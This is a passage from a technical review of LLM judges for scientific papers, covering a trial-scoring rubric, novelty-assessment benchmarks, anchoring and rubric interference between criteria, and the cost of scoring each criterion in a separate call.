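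That net figure combines about 45 hypotheses that stopped being surprising with about 14 that became surprising, so the earlier findings sometimes moved the prior further from what the same model believed after the test. That later belief isn't necessarily true either. Showing every earlier finding worked slightly less well than showing 25.

Agarwal and colleagues collected beliefs as verbal answers, from "definitely false" (scored 0) to "definitely true" (scored 1), and averaged several samples. This scale is adequate for spotting large shifts but too coarse for the homeopathic claim. The next answer above "definitely false" scores 0.25, so a judge can't easily express a probability of 1 in 1,000 or distinguish it from 1 in 50.

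### The rubric written out

This version is for trials of a treatment. Other kinds of study need different checks.

*Prior plausibility.* Show the judge the claim and any earlier findings, but not this study's results.

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the treatment, the patients, the outcome and the smallest effect that would count.
2. Name a class of similar earlier claims and estimate what share of them proved true. Do the same for a second class that a reasonable person might prefer.
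3. Give the probability that the claim is true, as "1 in N" if it is below 1%, and explain any departure from the share in your preferred class.
4. Ignore the quality of this study and the novelty and importance of the claim.

*Internal validity.*

1. State the inference that the report draws from its data.
2. Answer "yes", "no" or "not reported" to each question, and copy the passage that supports each "yes" or "no".
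   - Did the researchers assign patients at random?
   - Were patients and outcome assessors unaware of who received which treatment?
   - Did the researchers choose the main outcome before seeing the data?
   - Did at least 90% of patients in each arm finish, and does the report account for the rest?
   - Did the analysis keep patients in the arms to which the researchers assigned them?
   - Does the conclusion stay within the outcome and patients studied?
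3. If the questions miss a serious threat, describe it and copy the passage that reveals it. Count it as a "no" only if it would still be a threat with a different treatment and the opposite result.
4. Assign a level. Give 5 if every answer is "yes", 4 if there is no "no" but something is "not reported", 3 for one "no", 2 for two or more, and 1 if there is no comparison group.
5. Ignore how likely the claim is, which way the result went, and the study's novelty, importance and style.

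*Evidential strength.*

1. State the main result, with its size and standard error if the report gives them.
2. List the rivals to the claim. Include chance, every threat you found under validity, and an undetected error.
3. Suppose that the claim is true, and estimate how often this design would produce this result. Repeat for each rival.
4. Suppose that the claim is false, and estimate how likely each rival was before anyone saw the result.
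5. Report the ratio of the claim to each rival and to all of them combined. Do not use the prior probability of the claim.

Applied to the sound homeopathic trial, with invented passages from its report, the rubric gives the following.

| Item | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | "A computer-generated list determined each patient's treatment." |
| Blinding | Yes | "Neither patients nor doctors knew who received the placebo." |
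| Outcome chosen first | Yes | "We registered monthly migraine days as our main outcome before enrolment." |
| Patients finished | Yes | "Six of the 120 patients in each arm withdrew." |
| Arms kept intact | Yes | "We analysed all 240 patients in their original arms." |
| Conclusion within data | Yes | "The tablet reduced migraine days in these patients." |
| **Validity** | **5 out of 5** | Every answer is "yes" |
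| **Evidential strength** | **10.8** | About 16 against chance and 1.6 against an undetected error |
| **Prior plausibility** | **1 in 1,000** | Remedies diluted until little or nothing remains |

A judge who thinks the homeopathic tablet can't possibly work, or who suspects a contaminated batch, can record that opinion separately without changing the validity score of 5. The flawed homeopathic trial and the flawed drug trial both get a 2 for validity because they fail on blinding, the choice of outcome and dropouts.

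The level rule is crude because it treats a lack of blinding and a late choice of outcome as equally serious, though in some fields one of them would be fatal. Experts in each field should decide which failures justify a 2 on their own.

### Does "ignore plausibility" work?

The rubric contains several instructions to ignore something, and we don't know whether judges can follow them. None of the studies covered here tested an instruction to ignore plausibility when scoring validity. Wang and colleagues told their judge that feasibility and technical soundness "must not affect the novelty score", but don't report checking whether it followed this instruction. In the chat study, a similar instruction not to mix criteria seemed to have little effect.

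Igoe and colleagues ran the closest test when they told models to start from 50%, which is a way of telling them to set their own priors aside. The instruction improved calibration a little but made the models worse at ranking supported hypotheses above unsupported ones. They seem to have lost some useful information along with the unwanted prior. A validity judge might lose less, because a prior is relevant to whether a hypothesis is true but not to whether a study's design is sound.

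An instruction to ignore plausibility should therefore stay in the rubric only if it narrows the gap between the two sound trials without narrowing the gap between sound and flawed ones. Suppose that without the instruction a judge gives the sound drug trial 5, the sound homeopathic trial 3 and the flawed drug trial 2. If adding the instruction changes all three scores to 4, the judge no longer marks down the homeopathic trial for being implausible, but it also no longer scores the flawed trial below the sound ones.

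## Scoring novelty against earlier work

A judge can score the validity of a trial from its report alone, but to score novelty it must also compare the report with earlier work. The report of the homeopathic trial wouldn't show that researchers were testing homeopathy for migraine in the 1990s unless it cited those trials. A model may have learned some of the literature in training, but it can't quote it reliably, and its training data leaves out anything published after the cutoff. It is safer to give the judge the most similar earlier work or have it search.

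### From a contribution to its closest match

Several systems from 2026 divide the job into similar steps. The judge first *extracts the contribution*, meaning what the authors say they have added. *NoveltyScope* (2026) takes at most two contributions from a paper, copies a short passage claiming each one, and leaves out claims that only report a better number. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) extracts up to four claims and labels each by type, so it compares a claimed result only with earlier results. Extracting claims separately is useful because a trial can test an old idea with a new dose.

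The judge then retrieves earlier work. *NoveltyScope* describes the contribution in general technical terms rather than the authors' own names for their methods, which earlier papers wouldn't contain. It searches separately for work on the same problem and for earlier uses of the same approach. The search needs a cutoff date so that later papers don't count as earlier work.

The judge next compares each of the paper's claims with earlier work. For each contribution, *OpenNovelty* (2026) has the judge decide whether an earlier paper can refute its novelty, can't refute it, or whether this is unclear. To support a refutation, the judge pairs a quotation from the new paper with one from the earlier paper. *PRISM* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check what reviewers say about novelty, but its judge sees only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers, so it could miss a result reported in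 the body of a paper.

Finally, the judge scores the contribution and cites the closest match. One earlier paper can show that a claim is old, but the search may miss that paper, so the judge should also report how many papers it examined. If half of all claims are old and the search finds the earlier paper 80% of the time, a claim with no match still has a 17% chance of being old. If 90% of claims are old, that chance rises to 64%.

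The novelty criterion for the trial rubric could read as follows.

1. State each contribution in one plain sentence, without any names the authors coined, and copy the passage that claims it.
2. Name the closest earlier work and copy the passage that comes nearest to the contribution.
3. Say what differs. If nothing comes close, write "no match found", not "new".
4. Assign a level. Give 1 if earlier work contains the whole contribution, 2 for a minor variation, 3 for known parts in a new combination or setting, and 4 if some part has no match.
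5. Report where you searched, up to what date, and how many works you examined.
6. Ignore whether the claim is likely, important or well supported.

The homeopathic trial would get a 1 or a 2, with one of the 1990s trials as its closest match. A first trial of the established drug in slow-release form would get a 3. The levels are adapted from the scale in *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026). This version leaves out that scale's fifth level, for ideas that might also open new research directions, because it concerns importance.

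### Judges that rarely say "not novel"

Schopf and Färber's benchmark, RINoBench, tests the scoring step. It has 1,381 research ideas from 2022 and 2023 ICLR submissions, each with a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' scores. Along with each idea, the judge gets the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average.

Seven models scored the 277 test ideas, and none identified any of the 15 that were "not novel". They mostly answered 3 or 4. The main measure, macro-F1, is high when a judge finds the ideas at each level without overusing that level, and it counts all five levels equally. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2 out of 100, but picking levels at random would score about 18.5. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have been off by 0.86.

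The models' explanations were much better than their scores. By GPT-4.1's count, the explanations covered 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what already existed, and invented few others. The models seem to have found the relevant considerations but not arrived at the reviewers' score.

The labels may explain some of the gap. ICLR asked reviewers to score "novelty and significance" together, so a reviewer could give a low score to a new but unimportant idea. RINoBench also takes the related work from each paper's own citations, so it doesn't test whether a judge can find an earlier paper that the authors missed.

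### Model-written questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares LLM judges with experts. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer-science papers. Models read the earlier work behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. For 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges then decided whether the reconstructed question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question came from GPT-5.5.

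| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The scoring rule inflates the LLM judges' preference for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 wins if any of its five questions outscores the authors' single question. If all six were equally good and the judge scored them at random, without ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six, or 83%, which is close to Gemini's 82%. The rule can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions, but the experts weren't very consistent. They gave the same answer in 60% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% that their overall preferences alone would produce.

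The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and too close to the background papers. When asked about this directly, the LLM judges rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues consider these answers a good match for the experts' views on obviousness, with agreement of 72% and 76% for the first expert and 46% and 50% for the second. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched the first expert 78% of the time and the second 56%. Asking the judges this narrower question changed their preference, but it didn't help them identify the cases in which an expert preferred GPT-5.5's question.

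### Verdicts that change with the prompt

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 154 ideas from ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised as original. It paired each idea with a less novel one, either from a rejected paper or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked the judges to pick the more novel of the two.

With one prompt, the judge read that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and had to pick the novel one. With a second prompt, it had to pick the novel idea without any mention of reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human-written ideas, accuracy fell by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but by 21 for Claude Opus 4.6.

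The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than its human-written partner. A professor who compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources judged the generated idea less novel each time. The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Giving judges five abstracts of related papers improved some of them by up to 16 points and made little difference to others. The researchers also examined ten cases in which the abstracts turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found that judges had both underrated and overrated novelty. In one case, the judge saw separate papers on two concepts and dismissed their combination, which the reviewers had considered novel. In another, the judge first recognised an idea as a combination of known parts, but then called it novel compared with the abstracts, apparently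 treating an incomplete search as evidence of novelty.

More searching didn't fix the problem. When judging whether single ideas were novel, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and reached a macro-F1 of 78 compared with 89 for Opus. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt. These results give little reason to expect a longer procedure to be more accurate. The main benefit of a longer procedure is that an author can look up the cited paper and dispute the comparison.

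### Later impact as a test of novelty

Another way to check a judge is to wait and see what researchers publish. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 research ideas, half of them after retrieving papers from before June 2023 and half without retrieval. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months, using *embeddings*, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. A paper counted as a match if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the idea's. Each matching paper received an impact score:

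impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

The citation count is rescaled to between 0 and 1, and venue is 1 for a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it has no matches.

For the 100 ideas written with retrieval, this score correlated at −0.29 with novelty ratings from Qwen3-32B, the only judge. For the other 100, the correlation was −0.14, which isn't significantly different from zero. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

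That may be true, but the measure can't show it, because ideas score higher when they resemble what other researchers soon did. An idea on a crowded topic has more papers to match, while an original idea that nobody pursued within 30 months gets 0, as Jiang acknowledges. Even a perfect judge's novelty ratings could therefore correlate negatively with this score. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, so it could have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

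The result would still matter to a funder who wants to back ideas that the field is about to take up, because it suggests that a high novelty rating from Qwen3-32B does not help find them.

### Does unusual wording count as novelty?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, rely less on the judge's opinion. Their benchmark for research ideas retrieves related papers and measures how similar their embeddings are to the idea's. It combines the highest and the average similarity into one number, *s*, and converts *s* to a scale from 0 to 5 on which greater similarity means a lower score:

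s = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

distance score = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − 0.72))))

novelty = 0.7 × distance score + 0.3 × the model's own estimate

The highest similarity gets more weight because one close precedent can be enough to show that an idea isn't new. If the closest paper has a similarity of 0.85 and the average is 0.65, *s* is 0.77 and the distance score is about 1.8. If the model's estimate is 4, the idea's novelty score is 2.4.

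If the authors then describe the same idea in less familiar terms, and the similarities fall to 0.75 and 0.60, its novelty score rises to 3.3. The figures are invented, but any formula based on textual distance has this weakness. Such a formula can also give a new claim a low score. A report that the established migraine drug does *not* work would be new, but it might differ from earlier reports by a single word.

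RQ-Bench provides some evidence that distance from earlier work can be a misleading measure of novelty. With both embedding models tested, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the language models' questions were. A distance score would therefore have been higher on average for the language models' questions, although the experts found the authors' questions less obvious than GPT-5.5's.

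Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that the distance score alone correlated at 0.698 with human novelty judgments, compared with 0.651 for the model's estimate alone and 0.724 for the two combined. Distance therefore seems to carry some useful information. However, their expert study covered overall rating, contribution and soundness, so it doesn't support the novelty score. Distance is probably most useful for choosing which papers the judge should read, with the verdict based on a comparison of the claims.

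### Two different errors

A judge can wrongly give a claim a low prior because the claim is new. For example, it might find no earlier trial of the slow-release drug and rate the claim implausible, although the ordinary version of the drug works. Naming a reference class should help, because the judge then has to consider how similar claims turned out, even if nobody has made this exact claim before.

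A judge can also mistake a novel-sounding idea for a new one. If the homeopathic report called its tablet a "serially attenuated neuromodulator", a judge might give it a high novelty score without noticing that the treatment is two centuries old. The novelty score itself would then be wrong, even if no other score was affected. Restating the contribution in plain words before searching should help with this error, but it would not help with the low prior in the first case.

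Scoring novelty separately can keep it from affecting the other scores, but the novelty score can still be inaccurate. The standard prompt in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* asked judges about novelty alone and told them to disregard feasibility and clarity, but they still made many mistakes. GPT-4o's originality scores for finance papers were almost unrelated to its correctness scores, but that doesn't show that they were accurate measures of originality.

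A sensible precaution is to ask for the novelty verdict with two or three reasonable prompts. If the answers differ, the judge should report "unclear" along with the closest earlier work, and a person who knows the field can decide.

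## Scoring each criterion in a separate call

The trial rubric already needs more than one prompt, because the plausibility judge must not see the results and the novelty judge needs earlier papers. Internal validity and evidential strength could still share a call, since both depend on the full report. Many LLM judges score every criterion in one call because it is cheaper, but each score a model writes can affect the ones it writes afterwards.

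### How one score anchors the next

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on what it has already written. Suppose a judge scores the sound homeopathic trial on every criterion in one call, starting with plausibility. It writes "1 in 1,000, because almost none of the original substance remains", and that sentence can then influence its validity score. Stureborg and colleagues described this kind of anchoring in LLM judges in 2024, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites their work as one reason to judge criteria separately.

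A judge can't anchor its validity score to a plausibility score it hasn't written yet, so asking for validity first is a simple precaution. However, the plausibility criterion is still in the prompt and may influence the judge. A model that reasons before answering may also consider every criterion before it writes any score. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* examined one model's reasoning and found that the model often discussed several criteria in one paragraph or went back to earlier ones.

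Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps the other scores, and the reasons given for them, out of the judge's context. It keeps out the other criteria only if the prompt omits them. A prompt that contains the whole rubric and ends with "now score item 3" still includes them.

### Separate calls and halo

The most direct test of separate calls comes from Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters*. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays, with one call for each of the five competencies. The median residual halo (the correlation left after allowing for the quality of the essay) fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges.

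A simplified model with two scores shows how much anchoring this would take. Let *h* be the correlation between the judge's errors on the two criteria when it scores them separately. If each point of error in the first score then moves the second by λ points, and the two errors are otherwise equally large, the correlation in a joint call is

r = (h + λ) / √(1 + 2λh + λ²)

With *h* at 0.16, a λ of about 0.16 is enough to raise the correlation to 0.31. On this model, an essay scored 40 points too high for grammar would therefore be scored about 6 points too high for argument. An effect this small would be hard to notice in any single essay.

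Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistered analysis and labels it exploratory. The judges ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from call to call, so separate calls give each score its own random error. That error lowers the correlations even if the judge's assessment of the essay is the same. The test also didn't measure whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones, so although it shows less halo, it doesn't show that the scoring improved.

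The remaining 0.16 can't come from anchoring, because no call included the scores from the others. It might come from the essay itself, if neat spelling makes the argument look better, or from a general impression of the essay that the judge forms anew in each call. Lai and colleagues saw something similar in human raters who scored one trait each.

### Rubric interference

Halo is a pattern across many texts. A change in a single verdict is easier to test for, because a verdict on one criterion shouldn't depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* calls a change that does depend on them *rubric interference*, and looks for it with four operations that keep the text and the criterion of interest the same.

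- *Expansion* compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it when the judge sees the full set.
- *Subsetting* compares a smaller set of criteria with a larger one that contains it.
- *Reordering* puts the same criteria in a different order.
- *Noise injection* adds criteria written for an unrelated text.

They applied these to three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations with an average of 11.5 yes-or-no criteria each, of which the researchers used at most ten. ResearchQA has answers to scientific questions, with up to eight criteria scored from 0 to 4. FLASK has general instructions with the same three criteria every time, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four judges, kept the same verdict.

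| Change to the prompt | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the full set | 88.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Different order | 90.0% | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% | 72.6% | 69.4% |

Even when a judge keeps most of its verdicts, it often changes at least one per sample. Moving from separate calls to a joint one left every verdict unchanged for only 36% of samples in HealthBench, 25% in ResearchQA and 41% in FLASK. FLASK's figure is the highest only because it has just three criteria. If each verdict had an independent 70.1% chance of staying the same, all three would do so 34% of the time. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, which for HealthBench is only 50 samples, so the 95% interval around the 36% runs from about 24% to 50%.

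The noise test helps to separate interference from anchoring. The unrelated criteria came after the real ones, so the judge should have scored the real ones first. Nearly a third of the FLASK verdicts changed anyway, which suggests that merely having extra criteria in the prompt can shift a score. The result also weakens the defence that a judge learns something useful from seeing related criteria together, since the added criteria had nothing to do with the text.

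Some of the interference may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The researchers argue that it isn't random noise, because repeating the same prompt gave the same result at least 98% of the time for each judge. But their judges always chose the most likely next token, so repeated runs would hardly differ anyway. A better baseline would be a harmless change to the prompt, such as a reworded instruction, which might also have flipped many verdicts. Sensitivity to wording would not as easily explain why the effect grows with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's isolated and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

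Interference between criteria can move their scores in opposite directions, unlike a halo effect, in which a general impression moves them the same way. In one FLASK example, the judge Qwen3-14B read an answer that filled in a blank with "business ethics management" and cited no source. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them in separate calls, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality in a joint call. The total stayed the same, so checking only the total would have missed both changes.

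### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The same paper proposes a remedy for people who want to keep the joint call. *Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment* (SARA) uses no human labels and trains a judge to give, in a joint call, the same verdict on each criterion that it would give when scoring that criterion alone.

1. The judge scores a text on all its criteria in one call, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each.
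2. A program cuts the reply into one piece per criterion.
3. A second copy of the judge, the "teacher", reads each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Training moves the judge's own token probabilities towards the teacher's. A second training target keeps the format of the reply intact.
5. The teacher's weights move a tiny step towards the judge's, so that it changes slowly and gives a stable target.

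The researchers also shuffled the criteria during training and sometimes added unrelated ones. The table shows how often the joint call matched the separate calls on every criterion, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
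| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains on ResearchQA and FLASK are large, though the trained judges still changed at least one verdict in 41% or more of the samples. On HealthBench, Qwen3-14B's gain was only two samples out of 50, and Qwen3-32B didn't improve. The training seems to generalize across datasets, because a Qwen3-14B trained on ResearchQA kept 82% of its verdicts on FLASK, about as many as one trained on FLASK.

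The researchers measured *attention*, the weight the model gives to each earlier part of the text while writing, to see how training had changed it. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave 17% of its attention to its analysis of the first criterion while writing its analysis of the second, across ten ResearchQA samples. After training, it gave 5%. This fits the anchoring explanation, but the sample is small, and attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the verdict.

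Reasoning doesn't seem to stop a judge's verdicts from changing when it scores several criteria in one call. The untrained Qwen3-14B gave the same verdict on every criterion as it did in separate calls in 22% of ResearchQA samples with its reasoning mode on, and 23% with it off. SARA raised the 22% only to 29%, partly because free-form reasoning is hard to split into one piece per criterion.

All these figures measure consistency, but a judge can be consistently wrong. The researchers also compared the HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1. For the two larger Qwen models, isolated verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often than joint ones did. For the two smaller models, joint verdicts agreed more often; Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed 77% of the time and its isolated verdicts 73%. SARA then made Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts more consistent with its isolated ones but lowered their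 agreement with GPT-4.1 to 73%. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, but the result shows that isolated verdicts aren't necessarily better.

### Accuracy and cost

Comparing scores with human labels is a better test of accuracy, and Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch did this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks, mostly essays, chatbot answers and dialogues, with 5,003 human verdicts, each on a single criterion. Three inexpensive judges from 2026 scored every text twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with a single request for the whole rubric. The judges are listed in the table as Luna (GPT-5.6 Luna), Gemini (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and DeepSeek (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

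| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, one request per criterion | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost, whole rubric at once | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Accuracy gain from judging the whole rubric at once | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Verdicts that differ between the two modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when the same whole-rubric request is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

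Separate requests therefore didn't make these judges more accurate. The small advantage for whole rubrics comes from one set of essays by English learners, which all three judges scored far too low. Luna and Gemini scored these essays less harshly when given the whole rubric, and each gained about 6 points. Without those essays, the differences for all three judges could be due to chance. Of 27 comparisons between the modes (three judges on nine sets of texts), only four showed a significant difference before correction for multiple tests, two favoring each mode.

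The last row of the table helps check for rubric interference. About half of the verdicts that changed between modes would probably have changed in a rerun. On the texts that Rao and Callison-Burch ran a second time, changing the mode altered 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than a rerun did. The two modes ran eight days apart, so an update to one of the models could account for part of that difference. The difference is smaller than the 11% to 30% for Qwen3-32B, though the texts and criteria differ too.

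Feuer and colleagues similarly found that scoring one criterion at a time left their ranking of chat models largely unchanged. Separate calls can halve halo without improving accuracy, possibly because halo sometimes helps. If good essays tend to be good in every way, an organisation score based on the judge's general impression will often be right, even when the organisation itself is hard to assess.

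The same shortcut fails on the sound homeopathic trial, where the low plausibility is no evidence about the quality of the randomisation. Such cases are rare in an ordinary benchmark, so a judge could get all of them wrong and lose little average accuracy. The benchmark results are therefore a reason not to expect separate calls to improve judging in general, but they don't settle whether separate calls help with cases like this one, which are the reason the rubric has separate scores.

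Scoring each criterion separately multiplied the number of requests by 4.9, but the cost by only 1.8 for Luna and Gemini, and by 1.2 for DeepSeek, based on its billed cost. Most of the money went on the judges' reasoning and explanations, which they produce for every criterion whether the criteria are scored together or separately. Even Gemini, the most expensive judge, cost about 0.4 cents per verdict. Each failure also loses fewer verdicts when requests are separate. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed whole-rubric requests, and nine verdicts to nine failed single-criterion requests.

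Research papers would be relatively more expensive to score this way, because they are much longer. Let *P* be the cost of reading the paper once, *c* the cost of judging one criterion after reading it, and *n* the number of criteria. Then

cost of separate calls / cost of one call = n(P + c) / (P + nc)

With four criteria, separate calls cost 1.6 times as much as one combined call if reading the paper costs the same as judging one criterion, and 3.1 times as much if reading costs ten times as much as judging. Prompt caching can reduce this ratio, because many providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if an earlier request began with the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so nearly all of Luna's separate requests were charged at full price for reading the text again. Putting the paper first and the criterion last would let later calls reuse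 the paper at the lower price, but someone would need to check that the new order doesn't change the scores.

### Hiding the rest of the rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source framework, AutoRubric, sends one request per criterion by default. The judge gets the criterion, its answer options and the text, and returns a verdict with an explanation. The framework also shuffles the answer options, in case the judge favours whichever comes first. The benchmark KWBench also shows its judge only one criterion per call.

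*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge answers on one criterion when the other criteria are hidden. The benchmark has 425 prompts that combine an image with a question, each with two answers from AI models. Human annotators compared the answers on up to five criteria, one at a time. For 315 of the prompts, they preferred different answers on different criteria. For instance, one answer might describe more of the picture while the other invents less. The 25 models that served as judges saw one criterion per call and were told to judge "strictly and exclusively" on it.

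The best judge, o4-mini, got every criterion right for 33% of the open-ended prompts and 53% of the reasoning prompts. These figures understate its accuracy on individual criteria, because a prompt has more than three criteria on average and one mistake fails it. On the open-ended prompts, o4-mini averaged 70% accuracy per criterion, so if its mistakes were independent, it would get about 30% of prompts entirely right. The benchmark is also hard by design, since Xiong and colleagues dropped every pair of answers on which three strong models had agreed about which was better overall.

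Pairs of criteria on which annotators' preferences conflicted are more informative. To get such a pair right, a judge must prefer one answer on the first criterion and the other on the second, so a judge that favours the same answer on both always fails. If mistakes on the two criteria were independent, a judge would get both right at a rate equal to the square of its accuracy on a single criterion.

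| Judge and task | Accuracy per criterion | Conflicting pairs right, if mistakes were independent | Conflicting pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% | 65% | 65.8% |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7% | 49% | 43.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B, open-ended | 55.2% | 30% | 8.4% |

On reasoning prompts, o4-mini shows no sign of an overall favourite. It does slightly worse on open-ended prompts, though it may simply be less accurate on the prompts that contain conflicts. UnifiedReward-7B, a small model trained to pick the better answer overall, almost always chose the same answer regardless of the criterion. Each call left out the other criteria and verdicts, so anchoring can't be the cause. The model may have applied its overall preference to every criterion, or it may have tended to choose the answer in a certain position, and these figures can't distinguish the two. In either case,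 separate calls didn't make it use the criterion it was given.

### Choosing between the designs

There are four practical ways to run a rubric with several criteria.

| Design | Other scores in view | Other criteria in view | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Yes, for later criteria | Yes | Lowest | Anchoring and interference |
| One call, shuffled order, repeated | Yes, in varying order | Yes | One full call per repeat | Averages the anchoring but doesn't remove it |
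| Separate calls to one model | No | No, if hidden | 1.2 to 1.8 times one call on short texts, more on papers | The same general impression can form in every call |
| A different model for each criterion | No | No, if hidden | Depends on the models | Differences in strictness between models |

Shuffling the order of the criteria works better as a check than as a remedy. If the validity score depends on whether it comes before or after plausibility, the joint call is unreliable for that paper. Averaging over several orders keeps the same criterion from always anchoring the others, but in most orders the validity score still comes after another score. Four shuffled calls also take more compute than four separate ones, because the judge scores every criterion each time.

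Using a *different model* for each criterion would be the closest equivalent of Lai and colleagues' separate groups of raters. Nobody seems to have tested this with LLM judges. One reason for caution is that models differ widely in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient and most severe judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* were 219 points apart on the same essays, which is more than a full step on each competency. If a severe model scored validity and a lenient one scored novelty, a paper could look original but unsound only because of which model scored which criterion.

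Having the judge score some papers that humans have already scored would help to correct its average offset from human scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of a judge's offset, but not its disagreements with humans about particular essays. The correction would need repeating for each criterion and each new model version, since one upgrade moved the scores by 133 points.

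The other reason is that different models often make the same mistakes. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets with graded scales, judges from different companies agreed with one another more than with the human labels. A second model may well have learned the same opinion of homeopathy from much the same texts.

The sensible default for the trial rubric is therefore to call one model separately for each criterion, with the rest of the rubric hidden. Separate calls don't cost much, they probably reduce halo, and there is no good evidence that they make scores less accurate. The evidence criterion is a partial exception, because its list of rival explanations includes every threat found under validity. A program can pass on those threats and the quoted passages without the validity score. The threats may still carry over some of the validity judge's overall assessment, so they should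 be worded as plainly as "35% of one arm dropped out".

### What the judge still sees

Hiding the other criteria could also backfire. If a judge rates a claim as absurd but has only a validity scale, it can reflect that only in the validity score. If it also had a plausibility scale, it might give a low score there and score the method on its merits, as the separate field for hidden error is meant to encourage. The instruction to ignore plausibility mentions the criterion without providing a scale for it. It is unknown whether judges need that scale, because the experiments above compared sets of criteria for chat answers, essays and dialogues, and none of them included plausibility.

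Separate calls can keep a judge from reading its own low plausibility score before it scores validity, but the same low estimate of plausibility can still affect the validity score. In the homeopathic trial, the validity judge still reads the name of the treatment, the positive result and the authors' conclusion, and it has learned from its training data what most scientists think of homeopathy. It could give the trial a 3 in either a separate or a joint call, and repeating the separate call would only make the 3 look more reliable. Keeping that estimate out of the validity score would require hiding the claim from the judge.

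## Hiding the conclusion from the validity judge

A claim can't affect a validity score if the judge doesn't know what the claim is. People running an LLM judge can withhold the study's results and conclusion, replace the treatment's name with a neutral label, or reveal the claim only after the judge has committed to a score (*staged disclosure*). Journals have tried withholding and staged disclosure with human reviewers. Most of the results don't measure how fairly reviewers judge methods, although they look impressive.

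### Results-blind review and Registered Reports

In *results-blind review*, reviewers first see only the rationale and methods of a finished study. The journal *BMC Psychology* launched a pilot of this in 2016. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016) explained in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* that impressive results were influencing editors and reviewers more than the validity of the design did.

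In a *Registered Report*, reviewers assess the study before the data exist. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the procedure.

1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan.
2. Reviewers suggest changes. If the plan is good enough, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan.
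3. The authors run the study and add the results and discussion.
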